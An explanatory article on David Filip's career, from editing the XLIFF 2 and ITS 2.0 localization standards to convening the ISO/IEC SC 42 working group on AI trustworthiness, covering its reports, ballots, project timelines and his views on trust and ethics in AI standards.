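# David Filip: from localization standards to AI trustworthiness standards

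## Who is David Filip, and what did he do in localization standards?

David Filip is a standards specialist with a doctorate in analytic philosophy. Since October 2018 he has convened WG 3, the working group on AI trustworthiness in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. His earlier field was localization, adapting software, documents or websites to another language and region, and he helped edit two standards in it. XLIFF (XML Localisation Interchange File Format) is a file format for passing text between translation tools, and ITS 2.0 (Internationalization Tag Set 2.0) is a way to mark content with instructions for translation and language processing.

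Filip received his doctorate from Masaryk University in Brno in 2004, according to XML Press' short biography, *David Filip*. VGS-IT's notice for one of his talks, *Standardization and Research* (2018), lists "Brno University", evidently the same place. He also has master's degrees in philosophy, art history, theory of art and German philology. Before 2011 he oversaw research and change projects at Moravia, a localization company now owned by RWS; neither biography gives the year he joined. He then became a research fellow at the Localisation Research Centre of the University of Limerick in Ireland. His starting date there is also approximate, though his University of Limerick profile dates his first role around the XLIFF committee to 2011.

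His next employer was the ADAPT Centre, a research centre on digital content at Trinity College Dublin. No source gives the exact date of the move. The XLIFF 2.0 standard of August 2014 still lists his Limerick address, and ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT Committee Shortlisted in OASIS Open Standards Cup* (2016) places him at ADAPT by June 2016. He kept some connection to Moravia, since he signed a mailing-list message in November 2018 as "Moravia Research Fellow" at ADAPT. He joined Huawei in January 2021, according to his speaker page at CPDP, a data protection conference.

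### What a standard is and who writes it

A standard is a published document of agreed rules or guidance that organisations may adopt, and that a law or contract may refer to. OASIS and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) are consortia that companies and research institutes join directly, and the members' staff write the standards in committees. ISO and IEC have countries as members, each represented by a national body, such as the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), which nominates experts and casts the country's vote. Filip worked in both kinds of organisation at once, editing XLIFF at OASIS while serving as NSAI's expert on ISO committees for terminology and language technology.

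The difference matters to anyone who wants to build software on a standard. In *Why XLIFF and Why XLIFF 2?*, Filip (2016) judges a standard's openness by what it costs to use and how visible its development is. W3C requires its members to license their patents royalty-free, and most OASIS committees work on similar terms. ISO and the other traditional bodies require only "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which allow a patent holder to charge. OASIS also keeps a permanent public archive of every message on its committees' working lists. It provides XLIFF for free, while ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for its *XLIFF (XML Localization Interchange File Format)* (2024).

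These committees include editors, convenors and national delegates. An editor turns the committee's decisions into text and has some influence over the wording, but the committee approves the result, so an editor named on a standard is not its author in the ordinary sense. A convenor chairs a working group and judges when it has reached consensus. A national delegate represents a country's national body and presents the position its experts have already agreed on.

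### How XLIFF 2 works

A software company that wants its manual in German, Japanese and Czech usually sends it to an agency. The agency passes the text to freelancers, and a second linguist revises the translation. They may each use a different program, but they all need the original and the translation side by side, sentence by sentence. Text paired this way is called bitext, a term from a 1988 article by the translation theorist Brian Harris.

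Early translation programs stored bitext, the source text paired with its translation, in their own formats. By Filip's account, other toolmakers followed Trados, the market leader, and made their programs read its files. Few people in the industry cared about an open alternative as long as Trados was independent of the large translation agencies. In 2005 SDL, a large agency, bought Trados. Translation buyers and some agencies then backed XLIFF, an open format that an OASIS committee had been developing since 2001, so that one agency would not control the only workable format. OASIS ratified version 1.2 in February 2008 and version 2.0, a redesign, in August 2014.

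OASIS's *XLIFF Version 2.1* (2018) defines programs by what they do to a file. An extractor takes the translatable text out of the original document and writes it as XLIFF. An enricher adds supporting data, such as suggestions from earlier translations. A modifier changes the file's existing content, which includes filling in the translation. A merger puts the finished text back into the original format. A writer is any program that produces an XLIFF file, and a single product can have several of these roles.

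Inside the file, text is divided into units, each typically a paragraph. A unit contains one or more segments, usually sentences, and every segment has a source and, once translated, a target. Within a unit, a translator may split a long sentence or join two short ones, but may not move source text to another unit. Targets can carry an order number, so a merger can rebuild the paragraph correctly even if the French version puts the first English sentence last. Material that needs no translation, such as page layout, can stay in a "skeleton", which modifiers and enrichers must not change.

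The conformance rules hold this chain together:

- Every writer must produce valid files.
- A program that meets a standard XLIFF element it cannot handle must preserve it, and it should also preserve other companies' private extensions.
- An application must accept a file it once wrote after a different application has modified or enriched it, provided the file still obeys the rules.

However, the standard covers merging only when the merger has as much information about the original format as the extractor had. So a customer can swap tools freely in the middle of the process, but the same product will normally handle both extraction and merging.

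The duty to preserve unfamiliar elements also makes a small core workable. The core of XLIFF 2 has only what a program needs to extract text, hold its translation and rebuild the document, and Filip puts it at 20% or less of what version 1.2 contained. Version 2.0 moved the rest into eight optional modules: translation candidates, glossary, format style, metadata, resource data, change tracking, size and length restriction, and validation. A tool with no glossary feature can ignore the glossary module, but it has to pass the glossary data on intact. Version 2.1 added a module for ITS and reduced change tracking to an informative extension, so there were still eight modules.

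### ITS 2.0, and one sentence followed through

XLIFF is used after a program has extracted the text, while ITS 2.0 is used earlier, in the web page or XML document that an author writes. W3C's *Internationalization Tag Set (ITS) Version 2.0* (2013) defines 19 "data categories", which are types of information that an author or a program can attach to content. The Translate category marks whether a passage should be translated. Other categories record, for example, the subject area of a text, the maximum storage size of a translation, or a machine translation system's confidence score for its output.

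An author can attach this information locally, with an attribute on an element, or globally, with a rule that selects every element matching a pattern. With global rules, authors don't have to mark each element, and a company can change its policy in one place. Local attributes override the rules, so authors can use them for exceptions. Elements also inherit marks from the elements that contain them, so in an XML document, a mark on an author's entry covers the first name and surname inside it.

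Take an invented program called Night Garden and one line from its help page. A German translator or a translation engine could easily turn the name into "Nachtgarten", so the writer protects it locally:

```
<p>Open <span translate="no">Night Garden</span> and sign in.</p>
```

If the company already labels all its product names with the class "product", one global rule does the same job for every page:

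```
<its:translateRule selector="//h:span[@class='product']" translate="no"/>
```

The extractor now writes the paragraph as an XLIFF unit. It stores the original tags separately, puts a pair of codes where they stood, and turns the ITS instruction into XLIFF's own annotation (`mrk`). After the translator has finished, the unit looks like this:

```
<unit id="u1">
  <originalData>
    <data id="d1">&lt;span translate="no"&gt;</data>
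    <data id="d2">&lt;/span&gt;</data>
  </originalData>
  <segment id="s1" state="translated">
    <source>Open <pc id="1" dataRefStart="d1" dataRefEnd="d2"><mrk
      id="m1" translate="no">Night Garden</mrk></pc> and sign in.</source>
    <target>Öffnen Sie <pc id="1" dataRefStart="d1" dataRefEnd="d2"><mrk
      id="m1" translate="no">Night Garden</mrk></pc> und melden Sie
      sich an.</target>
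  </segment>
</unit>
```

The merger takes the target, swaps the codes for the stored tags, drops the annotation and writes the German page:

```
<p>Öffnen Sie <span translate="no">Night Garden</span> und melden Sie sich an.</p>
```

The instruction is still there for whoever translates the page next, but the markup doesn't enforce it. ITS 2.0 specifies what information a program must make available and lets the program decide how to use it, so a tool that ignores the instruction could still let "Nachtgarten" through.

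The Translate category was easy because the XLIFF 2.0 core could already express it. Filip sorts the other categories by how much work they needed. Three also had full equivalents in XLIFF 2.0, five partly overlapped with existing features, and six needed new elements or attributes in the ITS module. The rest guide the extractor and have no use in the file after that.

### His roles, and the committees' products

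Filip co-chaired MultilingualWeb-LT, the W3C group responsible for ITS 2.0, and was one of the standard's eight editors, along with Shaun McCance, Dave Lewis, Christian Lieske, Arle Lommel, Jirka Kosek, Felix Sasaki and Yves Savourel. W3C's *Internationalization Tag Set (ITS) Version 2.0* (2012), an early draft from July of that year, lists six editors, not including Filip. ITS 2.0 became a W3C Recommendation, the final stage of the consortium's process, on 29 October 2013. W3C then closed the group and thanked it for finishing ahead of schedule.

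At OASIS, Filip was secretary, liaison officer and an editor of the XLIFF committee, which Bryan Schnabel chaired for both 2.0 and 2.1. Filip did not invent the format and was not an editor of version 1.2. The title page of OASIS's XLIFF 2.0 lists four editors in alphabetical order: Tom Comerford, Filip, Rodolfo Raya and Savourel. Version 2.1, an OASIS Standard since 13 February 2018, is probably the localization document that most reflects his work. It lists him first, ahead of Comerford, Soroush Saadatfar, Sasaki and Savourel, and ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT Committee Launches Public Review For #XLIFF V2.1* (2017) calls him the lead editor.

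He also chaired a sister committee, XLIFF OMOS (Open Model and Other Serializations), which he convened with Lewis. Its purpose was to describe the structure of XLIFF independently of XML and to produce a version called JLIFF in JSON, a data format common in web software. A separate committee was needed because the XLIFF committee's 2001 charter tied it to XML, and under OASIS rules a committee cannot change its purpose or patent terms without dissolving and starting again. A new committee could also choose OASIS's most permissive patent terms, which did not exist in 2001.

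XLIFF also became an ISO standard, one version behind the OASIS standard. OASIS reported in January 2018 that version 2.0 had passed its ISO ballot unanimously. ISO published the first edition, *XLIFF (XML Localisation interchange file format)*, on 1 December 2017 and withdrew it in July 2024 in favour of a second. The second edition appears to be version 2.1, because its table of contents at DIN, the German standards institute, includes the ITS module and a summary of changes since 2.0, both of which belong to that version. The ISO catalogue still describes the second edition as XLIFF 2.0, which looks like a leftover from the first.

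### His case for XLIFF 2

Filip wrote *Why XLIFF and Why XLIFF 2?* for managers and translators, and says he wants to equip them to press for XLIFF 2 in their organisations. It is advocacy by one of the format's editors, but it also makes a real argument.

Filip first argues that storing the bitext, the pairing of source and target text, avoids wasted effort. Every translator makes this pairing, if only mentally. A literary translator who keeps no record of it has to rebuild it each time she revises her work, and her editor then has to rebuild it again. Alan Melby and colleagues had objected that cutting a text into segments beforehand imposes a reading on the translator and may limit creativity. Filip replies that this matters little in industrial work, and that translators can redraw the segments in most current tools and in XLIFF 2 itself. That seems right for manuals, but a novelist's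 translator who recasts whole paragraphs would still be constrained by the fixed unit.

Filip next considers who controls the stored bitext. Large agencies with their own software have a motive to keep customers dependent on it, and smaller customers tend to leave the matter to their agency. Only the biggest buyers have enough bargaining power to insist on an open format. His main example is Microsoft, which maintained a proprietary translation tool for over 20 years. In 2011 and 2012 it abandoned the tool, adopted XLIFF 1.2 for the Windows help texts and joined the work on XLIFF 2. It later released its XLIFF 2.0 code as open source. The example shows that a very large buyer found the open format cheaper than maintaining its own, but not that a mid-sized company would.

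XLIFF 1.2 was already a success, but Filip says the committee broke with it because everything in 1.2 was core, so toolmakers each picked the parts they liked. The committee had also allowed two styles of marking formatting inside a sentence without defining how one maps onto the other. The only feature that every tool shared was the pairing of source and target. He adds that a break causes little disruption, since an XLIFF file has done its main job once the translation is back in the original document. But he concedes that many organisations keep their XLIFF files for other purposes, and that a break would be more disruptive for them.

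Filip is critical of a rival effort called Interoperability Now!, an agreed profile of XLIFF 1.2. Three toolmakers and one buyer launched it in 2010 and 2011 because they did not want to wait for XLIFF 2.0. By his account, they ended up with mailing lists and fortnightly meetings like any standards body, and released their work in late 2013, just as 2.0 was stabilizing. Filip knew the project first-hand, having co-presented it in 2011, according to his own reference list.

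### Slow and partial adoption

The weak point of XLIFF 2 has been uptake. The best figures come from a survey that Filip himself co-wrote. Morado Vázquez and Filip (2018), in *XLIFF 2.1 support in CAT tools*, collected answers from five makers of translation software in the autumn of 2017. All five said that their tools supported the core. Support for the modules was thinner:

| Module | Tools supporting it, of five |
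|---|---|
| Metadata | 4 |
| Translation candidates | 3 |
| ITS | 3 |
| Glossary | 2 |
| Format style | 2 |
| Resource data | 2 |
| Validation | 2 |
| Size and length restriction | 1 |

Morado Vázquez and Filip read this as early support for a robust specification, but the numbers are weaker evidence than that. The answers were self-reported, and they also served as "statements of use", of which OASIS requires at least three before a text can become a candidate standard. The five respondents were therefore early adopters, not a sample of the market. According to OASIS, the statements came from Sasaki, Saadatfar, ENLASO, SDL and Umbraco. Sasaki and Saadatfar were editors of XLIFF 2.1, and ENLASO employed a third editor, Savourel. None of the five had tested a round trip with another company's tool, although the format is meant for such exchanges. SDL's Trados Studio, the best-known product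 in the group, could open and edit XLIFF 2.1 files but could extract documents only to version 1.2.

People in the industry disagreed about why XLIFF 2.0 was adopted slowly. *XLIFF 2.x… the translator's panacea?* (2018), a post on the translation technology blog multifarious, quotes an article that blamed toolmakers, and calls some of the article's claims misguided. Filip's analysis also points towards toolmakers, at least those that belong to large agencies, since they gain least from letting customers leave.

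Later evidence is scattered and comes mostly from vendors. Brena's company post *XLIFF 2.0 support in XTM Cloud*, updated in December 2024, ten years after OASIS approved version 2.0, reports full support for the 2.0 core and partial support for two modules. The localization company Locize says version 1.2 is the one every major tool reads and writes, and calls adoption of 2.x "incremental". Neither source gives the number of users.

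The committee has meanwhile continued its work, with Filip in a smaller role. OASIS's *XLIFF Version 2.2. Part 1* (2025) became a Committee Specification on 13 March 2025, which allows it to go forward as a candidate OASIS Standard. Raya and Lucía Morado Vázquez edited it, and Filip appears only in the acknowledgements, as a participant from Huawei. Version 2.2 adds a module for messages that vary with number or gender and remains compatible with 2.0 and 2.1. The committee also published the core as a separate, shorter document for toolmakers who do not want the modules. In *Validation of XLIFF 2.2*, Raya (2025) announced in September that a checking service for XLIFF files could now test the 2.1 and 2.2 core and three of the modules.

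## How did he come to lead the ISO/IEC group on AI trustworthiness, and what has it produced?

Filip came to AI standards from committees on computing infrastructure. While still helping to run the XLIFF committee, he served as an NSAI expert in two groups under JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. They were SC 38, on cloud and distributed computing, and WG 9, on big data.

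JTC 1 then set up SC 42, which first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. On 7 May JTC 1 moved the big data projects into SC 42 and disbanded WG 9, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). So part of Filip's existing field passed to the AI committee.

### From study group to working group

The Beijing meeting created one working group, on basic concepts, and three study groups. A study group explores a subject and suggests projects but does not write standards. An online history of SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024) lists Filip as convenor of the study group on trustworthiness and Barry Smith, also of NSAI, as its secretary.

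By October 2018 the study group had finished a report on robustness. SC 42's second plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, then created WG 3 and gave it the study group's unfinished topics. Filip became convenor, largely continuing a job he already had. The plenary also approved WG 3's first three projects, which were reports on bias, the robustness of neural networks, and trustworthiness in general.

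SC 42's programme originally excluded "societal concerns", including ethics. At its Beijing meeting, the committee asked ISO's management board to lift the exclusion, and the board agreed. At the October plenary, the committee divided the subject between WG 3 and WG 4, the group on use cases.

SC 42 reappointed Filip in October 2021. Three years later it appointed him again, for 2025–2027, with no recorded objection (Resolution 346 in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The convenors of WG 1 and WG 4 stepped down at the end of 2024, and WG 2 and WG 5 had already changed convenors, so Filip is the only one of SC 42's original working-group convenors still in post.

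He very probably still convenes WG 3 in late 2026, but the latest available list of officers that names him is a year old. It is in SC 42's business plan, circulated on 22 September 2025. NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) includes the WG 3 convenorship among posts held by Irish experts, but gives no names. His term has another year to run, and there is no sign of a successor.

### His national and JTC 1 roles

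According to the University of Limerick, Filip has also led the Irish delegation to SC 42 and chaired Ireland's mirror committee on AI, which decides the Irish position on SC 42's work. He has therefore presided over WG 3's discussions while also chairing the committee that responds to its drafts for Ireland. The mirror committee had 46 members in 2025, more than any other NSAI subcommittee on information technology.

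He convened a JTC 1 advisory group on open source software. CPDP's speaker page also lists him as JTC 1's facilitator for systems integration and its mentor for PAS, a procedure by which outside organisations submit their finished specifications to become ISO/IEC standards. He was also SC 42's liaison to SC 38 and to ISO's committee on language and terminology, both of which cover fields he already knew.

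### How a project becomes a standard

WG 3 cannot start a standard on its own authority. It recommends a project to SC 42, and the national bodies vote on whether to take it up. The project on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105, has gone through most of the stages:

| Stage | What happens | Human oversight project |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Experts explore a topic without committing to a document | Preliminary item 18966 |
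| Proposal | National bodies vote for twelve weeks on a proposed scope and outline | SC 42 called the vote in April 2023; approval followed in August |
| Preparatory | An editor and other experts write working drafts | Until late 2024 |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft | From 20 December 2024 |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on a Draft International Standard | From 24 November 2025 |
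| Approval | National bodies vote on a final draft | No date on record |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | Planned for March 2026 |

After the committee and enquiry stages, the group holds comment resolution meetings to decide how to handle each country's objections and suggestions. Any vote on a final draft takes eight weeks, according to ISO/IEC (2024).

Both the committee draft and the enquiry ran late. In October 2024, Filip's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024) aimed for a committee draft within a month, but ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024) gives 20 December as the start of the ballot on that draft. The enquiry was due in February 2025 and began nine months late, according to a later ISO/IEC entry (2025) for the project. The last recorded step was in Germany, where DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) invited public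 comments until 16 February 2026.

The route depends on the type of document. A Technical Report surveys a field and sets no requirements, so SC 42 can register one at a plenary without a new-project ballot. A Technical Specification is normative but provisional. It skips the enquiry stage, going from committee draft to one more ballot and then to publication. An International Standard is a full normative document and normally goes through every stage in the table. But a normative document does not always impose obligations, since some International Standards contain only guidance, as the one on human oversight will.

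### What WG 3 has published

Filip's October 2024 report lists ten WG 3 publications: five Technical Reports (TR), two Technical Specifications (TS) and three International Standards. SC 42 had published about 32 documents by then, so WG 3 produced nearly a third of them.

| Document | Year | Subject | Project editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | 2020 | Overview of trustworthiness | Orit Levin (US) |
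| TR 24029-1 | 2021 | Robustness of neural networks, overview | Arnault Ioualalen (France) |
| TR 24027 | 2021 | Bias | Adam Leon Smith (UK) |
| TR 24368 | 2022 | Ethical and societal concerns | Viveka Bonde (Sweden) |
| TR 5469 | 2024 | Functional safety | Takashi Egawa (Japan), Riccardo Mariani (Italy) |
| TS 25058 | 2024 | Guidance on evaluating quality | Olivier Blais (Canada) |
| TS 8200 | 2024 | Controllability | Xiaoqi Cao (China) |
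| 23894 | 2023 | Guidance on risk management | Peter Deussen (Germany) |
| 24029-2 | 2023 | Robustness of neural networks, formal methods | Arnault Ioualalen (France) |
| 25059 | 2023 | Quality model for AI systems | Adam Leon Smith (UK) |

Filip is not an editor of any of them. His role was to track the deadlines and take recommendations to the plenary, so standards such as the one on risk management do not state his opinions. The editors come from nine countries, and several changed during a project. Jutta Williams of the United States, for example, was the first editor of the bias report, and Smith took over in 2019.

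SC 42 has since published at least three more documents, including a Technical Specification on treating unwanted bias (TS 12791) in October 2024 and documents on explainability and transparency in 2025.

Half of the first ten documents are surveys, and two others are titled as guidance. Surveys and guidance are a reasonable start in a field without settled terms, but they give an auditor or regulator little to check a product against. In 2024, Filip listed this among the group's key issues, writing that the group needed standards with verifiable requirements that could work alongside regulation. He also reported overlaps between groups. For example, WG 3 was writing about human oversight while WG 4 was writing about "human-machine teaming".

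### Meetings, ballots and missing contributors

WG 3 held 41 teleconferences between the April and October plenaries of 2024, or one to two a week. It devoted six each to human oversight and the planning of future projects, and five each to ethics and reliability. Most calls covered only one project each, so an expert could follow one subject without attending all of them.

The third part of the robustness series, which is meant to cover statistical methods for testing neural networks, had only two calls. Filip reported that the group had cancelled two of its meetings for lack of contributions. He asked for "more robust expert engagement", and SC 42 extended the project to 36 months. The committee had more than 800 experts in 2025, but they represent their countries and a convenor can't order them to write drafts, so a topic can stall for lack of contributors even after the national bodies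 have formally approved it.

In 2024 SC 42 voted on a proposal from WG 3's planning group for a project on managing the risks of generative AI, with 23 votes in favour, 6 against and 11 abstentions. Filip describes this as a 79.3% mandate, which is correct if abstentions are excluded. If they are included, support was 57.5%. The vote decided only whether to hold a formal new-project ballot. The project seems to have passed that ballot too, since SC 42's 2025 business plan lists generative AI risks among its new areas of work.

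Eleven countries also abstained on the second ballot for the bias specification, which passed by 28 to 1. Abstentions on this scale suggest that many members have no settled view on a draft. Even a vote in favour may not reflect close study. NSAI, for example, has a default voting policy to ensure it answers every ballot.

Outright opposition is usually limited to a few countries. At the October 2024 plenary, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a ballot on WG 3's reliability project, while Brazil, Germany and Luxembourg abstained. Germany and the United Kingdom objected to another WG 3 proposal, a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. Both ballots went ahead. SC 42's resolutions don't include reasons for the objections, so it isn't clear whether those countries disliked the subjects, the drafts or the growing workload.

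### Rewriting the scope of the nudging standard

The scope paragraph of a standard defines what it covers, and experts can spend a long time on it because it limits everything that follows. WG 3 had to revise the scope of ISO/IEC 25029, on AI-enhanced nudging. A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. An AI-enhanced nudge might come from a shopping app that learns which kind of reminder makes each customer buy.

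The project began in JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, and became a joint project under ISO's lead in April 2024. The inherited scope covered definitions, guidelines, methodologies and requirements for designing responsible nudges, as well as "processes for self-assessment or/and third-party audits to build a trustworthy ecosystem". Filip's report shows both the old and new versions. The new one omits that phrase, and the reason given is "not to violate CA neutrality".

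CA stands for conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a set of requirements. A company can check itself, a customer can check its supplier, or an independent auditor can do it. ISO and IEC's drafting rules call for requirements that work equally well in all three cases, leaving the choice between them to a law, a contract or a certification scheme. Under the old scope, the standard would have included procedures for self-assessment and independent audits, tying its requirements to particular ways of checking them.

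The other changes were smaller. The group changed "methodologies" to "a methodology" because it wanted a single consistent method. It changed the description of whom the standard should help protect to "individuals, groups of individuals and society as a whole", to match SC 42's standard on impact assessment. It also simplified a confusing passage about "horizontal" and "vertical" uses.

Filip's report describes all this as an editorial change, which seems to understate the deletion. The requirements and key indicators remain, so an auditor would still have criteria to check. But a company that wants a ready-made procedure for assessing its own nudges will have to find one elsewhere. At the same plenary, SC 42 approved a joint working group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, to write a general framework for AI assessment schemes. Rules about who checks what fit more naturally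 there, though the framework will not be specific to nudging.

The plenary's resolutions approve scope changes for two other projects but do not separately approve the new nudging scope. Still, the deletion appears to have lasted, since the abstract of the current draft, ISO/IEC's *AI-enhanced nudging*, doesn't mention self-assessment or audits.

The standard was originally due in January 2026, a timetable Filip called "aggressive". SC 42 extended the project to 36 months, with an enquiry due in June 2026 and publication in April 2027. The new schedule has held so far. DIN's *AI-enhanced nudging* (2026) lists a June draft and a German public enquiry that closed on 7 September.

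### Explainability, transparency and reliability

The explainability project took longest. SC 42 called the new-project ballot in October 2020 and planned to publish by the end of 2023. In 2024 Filip reported strong consensus on the content, but also complicated changes and editorial problems. SC 42 had already granted a nine-month extension, to November 2024, and the project missed that date too. The document appeared in September 2025 as TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It describes methods for explaining a system's behaviour and gives guidance on which ones suit the needs of different people, such as researchers, policymakers or end users. Jaeho Lee of South Korea edited it.

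The transparency standard, edited by Rania Wazir of Austria, came out two months later. ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), sorts the types of information someone might need about an AI system and explains what each type means and whom it helps. An organisation can use it to decide what to disclose to a customer or a regulator. CEN-CENELEC adopted the same text as a European standard, also titled *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), in November 2025. Adoption alone gives it no special status under the EU AI Act.

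The reliability work is at a much earlier stage. The group circulated an outline (2024) in late August 2024, allowed eleven days for comments, and took the proposal to the October plenary. The formal ballot opened on 4 November, according to ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024). The project went ahead despite the objections from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and DIN's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2025) dates its start to 12 February 2025. The preliminary item was numbered 42118, and the planned Technical Specification is now TS 25570. It will set out reliability metrics and a statistical procedure for measuring reliability. On 27 May 2026 it was still a working draft, according to a later ISO/IEC entry (2026).

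WG 3 is also revising its finished quality model standard, ISO/IEC 25059. The second edition will update references to other software standards and add a model for AI services. SC 42 planned to publish it in September 2026, but a European catalogue entry for the draft, ISO/IEC (2025), gives July 2027 as the publication date. The enquiry closed on 12 March 2026.

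## What does he say makes AI trustworthy, and which risks does he stress?

Filip's clearest public statement about AI risk is in *It's all about trust*, an ISO magazine article that quotes him as convenor of WG 3. He says people fear AI "for the wrong reasons", because they imagine a malicious machine bringing about doomsday. He sees a far bigger problem in deep-learning systems' lack of transparency, which he says will lead to one of them making a decision that a human should have checked but didn't. The article is undated, but it refers to a 2019 EU document as published "earlier this year", so these are his views from 2019.

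In the same article, he says "We can never guarantee user trust", but he thinks a standards group can break trustworthiness down into aspects such as transparency, robustness, privacy and security, and recommend good practice for each.

In June 2020 he similarly said that AI systems must be "trustworthy, technically robust, controllable and verifiable over their entire lifecycle", according to ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT Researchers Contribute to IEC/ISO TR that Expands Standards for AI Trustworthiness* (2021). An undated talk abstract on the University of Limerick site describes trustworthiness and transparency as the biggest current topics in IT standardization worldwide. Searches found no statement from him on AI risk from 2025 or 2026, and his October 2024 report to SC 42 is about ballots and deadlines. The views described here therefore date from about 2019 to 2021, before AI systems that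 act on their own online were widely used, and he may have changed his mind since.

### What TR 24028 means by trustworthiness

The occasion for the June 2020 remark was the publication of TR 24028, WG 3's survey of the field. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces its text unchanged. TR 24028 defines trustworthiness, in the committee's words, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

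A "stakeholder" here is anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. Stakeholders' expectations vary with the product and its use, and a note to the definition gives twelve examples of characteristics that might matter, including reliability, privacy, safety and accountability. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020) doesn't rank these characteristics, and it leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope, so no product can pass or fail it.

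Trust is defined separately, as a person's degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. According to the report, most people can't follow how an AI system works internally, so their trust may depend on a simple explanation of its behaviour rather than on objective tests. This is a good reason for Filip's caution about guarantees.

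Trustworthiness also overlaps with quality, which software engineers already had standards for. In *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, a 2021 book chapter, Lewis, Filip and Pandit call the two "in a sense competing paradigms", since both deal with characteristics like robustness and security. In their view, quality depends on requirements that stakeholders help define, while trustworthiness takes people's expectations into account even if they have never stated them.

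Suppose a courier company buys an AI system to plan its vans' routes and helps to write the quality requirements: fast deliveries, low fuel use and a finished plan by six each morning. The system meets all of them by sending two hundred vans a day down a residential street, past a school. The residents never saw the requirements, but they expect their children to be able to cross the road. Because the system doesn't meet that expectation, it isn't trustworthy by the definition in TR 24028.

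The expectation also has to be verifiable. Someone could count the vans on each street and compare the number with a limit. But TR 24028 defines verification as confirming that a system fulfils *specified* requirements, so someone has to write down the residents' expectation first. Someone also has to decide what to do when the next street objects to the diverted vans, and the definition gives no rule for that.

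The report's practical approach is risk management. An organisation identifies its stakeholders and what they value, lists the sources of risk, chooses a control for each, and keeps testing and reviewing the results. It should count society at large and the environment among its stakeholders. The courier company therefore has a reason to consider the residents, but it still decides how much they matter.

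### Ethics without a chosen set of values

Whose expectations should count is partly an ethical question, and countries answer it differently. Filip addressed the problem in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (2020), written with Dave Lewis, Linda Hogan and P. J. Wall, all at the ADAPT Centre. The paper compared three prominent sets of principles, from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), the European Commission's expert group on AI, and the engineers' association IEEE.

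The authors picked out every statement that told someone what to do and classified it by its wording. "Must" made it a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. They counted 19 statements in the OECD document, all of them recommendations. The EU expert group's document had 68, including 21 requirements, and IEEE's had 43, including 13 requirements. The authors took the EU group's requirements as a sign that certification or enforcement might follow. The EU later passed its AI Act, but the count alone was weak evidence that it would. The classification involved some judgement, because the three documents did not use words like "must" and "should" consistently.

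The authors then matched the statements to ISO 26000, ISO's existing guidance on social responsibility. A statement could count under more than one area:

| ISO 26000 area | OECD | EU expert group | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 13 | 41 | 32 |
| Consumer issues | 3 | 30 | 21 |
| Organisational governance | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Community involvement and development | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Labour practices | 2 | 4 | 4 |
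| The environment | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Fair operating practices | 0 | 4 | 0 |

They worried most about the gaps in coverage of labour and fair operating practices. Automation was already causing concern about jobs, and a few multinationals dominated AI development, yet none of the three documents had a statement that fitted under fair competition. The environment got even less attention than labour, but this troubled them less, and they suggested that people see the link between computing and the environment as relatively simple.

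The exercise mattered to WG 3 because the group it set up in 2019 to document the ethical and societal issues of AI had to avoid adopting any particular set of values. This made it hard to use any of the three documents unchanged. The EU expert group based its principles on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which other countries have not signed up to. IEEE drew on a wider range of traditions but acknowledged that its principles might lean towards Western ethics.

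The paper gives examples of how deeply values can differ. At a UN conference in 1993, Singapore's delegation criticised the list of rights in the Universal Declaration as ethnocentric. Other Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but wanted regional history and culture to be considered in applying them. Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, gives more weight to relationships than to the individual. The paper concludes that a standard requiring worldwide agreement on values would probably run into problems.

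WG 3 therefore considered starting from ISO 26000, which ISO had already accepted. Building on an agreement that countries had already reached was sensible for a committee that works by consensus, but it was hardly neutral. Human rights are one of the six core areas of ISO 26000, and the paper has a section on how contested they are. ISO 26000 also works as a checklist of 37 issues, which can remind a drafting group to consider jobs or privacy but can't settle a conflict between them. The authors see such conflicts as a matter for the courts, or for politics where there is no suitable law.

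### Trust as a problem of interoperability

The paper proposes agreement on how to communicate about values rather than on the values themselves. It defines six roles. Four are in the value chain: the data provider and the AI system's creator, operator and user. The other two, the oversight authority and the "associate stakeholder", are outside it. The oversight authority might be a regulator or a company's own ethics board. An associate stakeholder is someone the system affects who isn't its user, such as a relative of a person who has supplied DNA data. In the courier example, the software firm is the creator, the courier company is the operator and the residents are associate stakeholders.

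The paper then lists 18 points where these parties exchange information and a standard might help. A creator could give an operator a declaration stating the limits of the system's accuracy and bias. An operator could report incidents to a regulator in a standard form, and users could pool their assessments of a product to support a class action. With a standard, a regulator in Germany and a buyer in South Korea could interpret the same declaration the same way, even if they disagreed about how much bias is acceptable.

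This resembles the way XLIFF defines programs by what they do to a file and sets rules for what they pass on. Filip should not get sole credit for the idea, since Lewis is the first author of both papers and had worked with him on localization standards. The comparison is also limited, because a program may fail to open an XLIFF file that a translation tool has damaged, while a declaration about bias can be correctly structured and still be false. The reader therefore needs some way to check the system itself.

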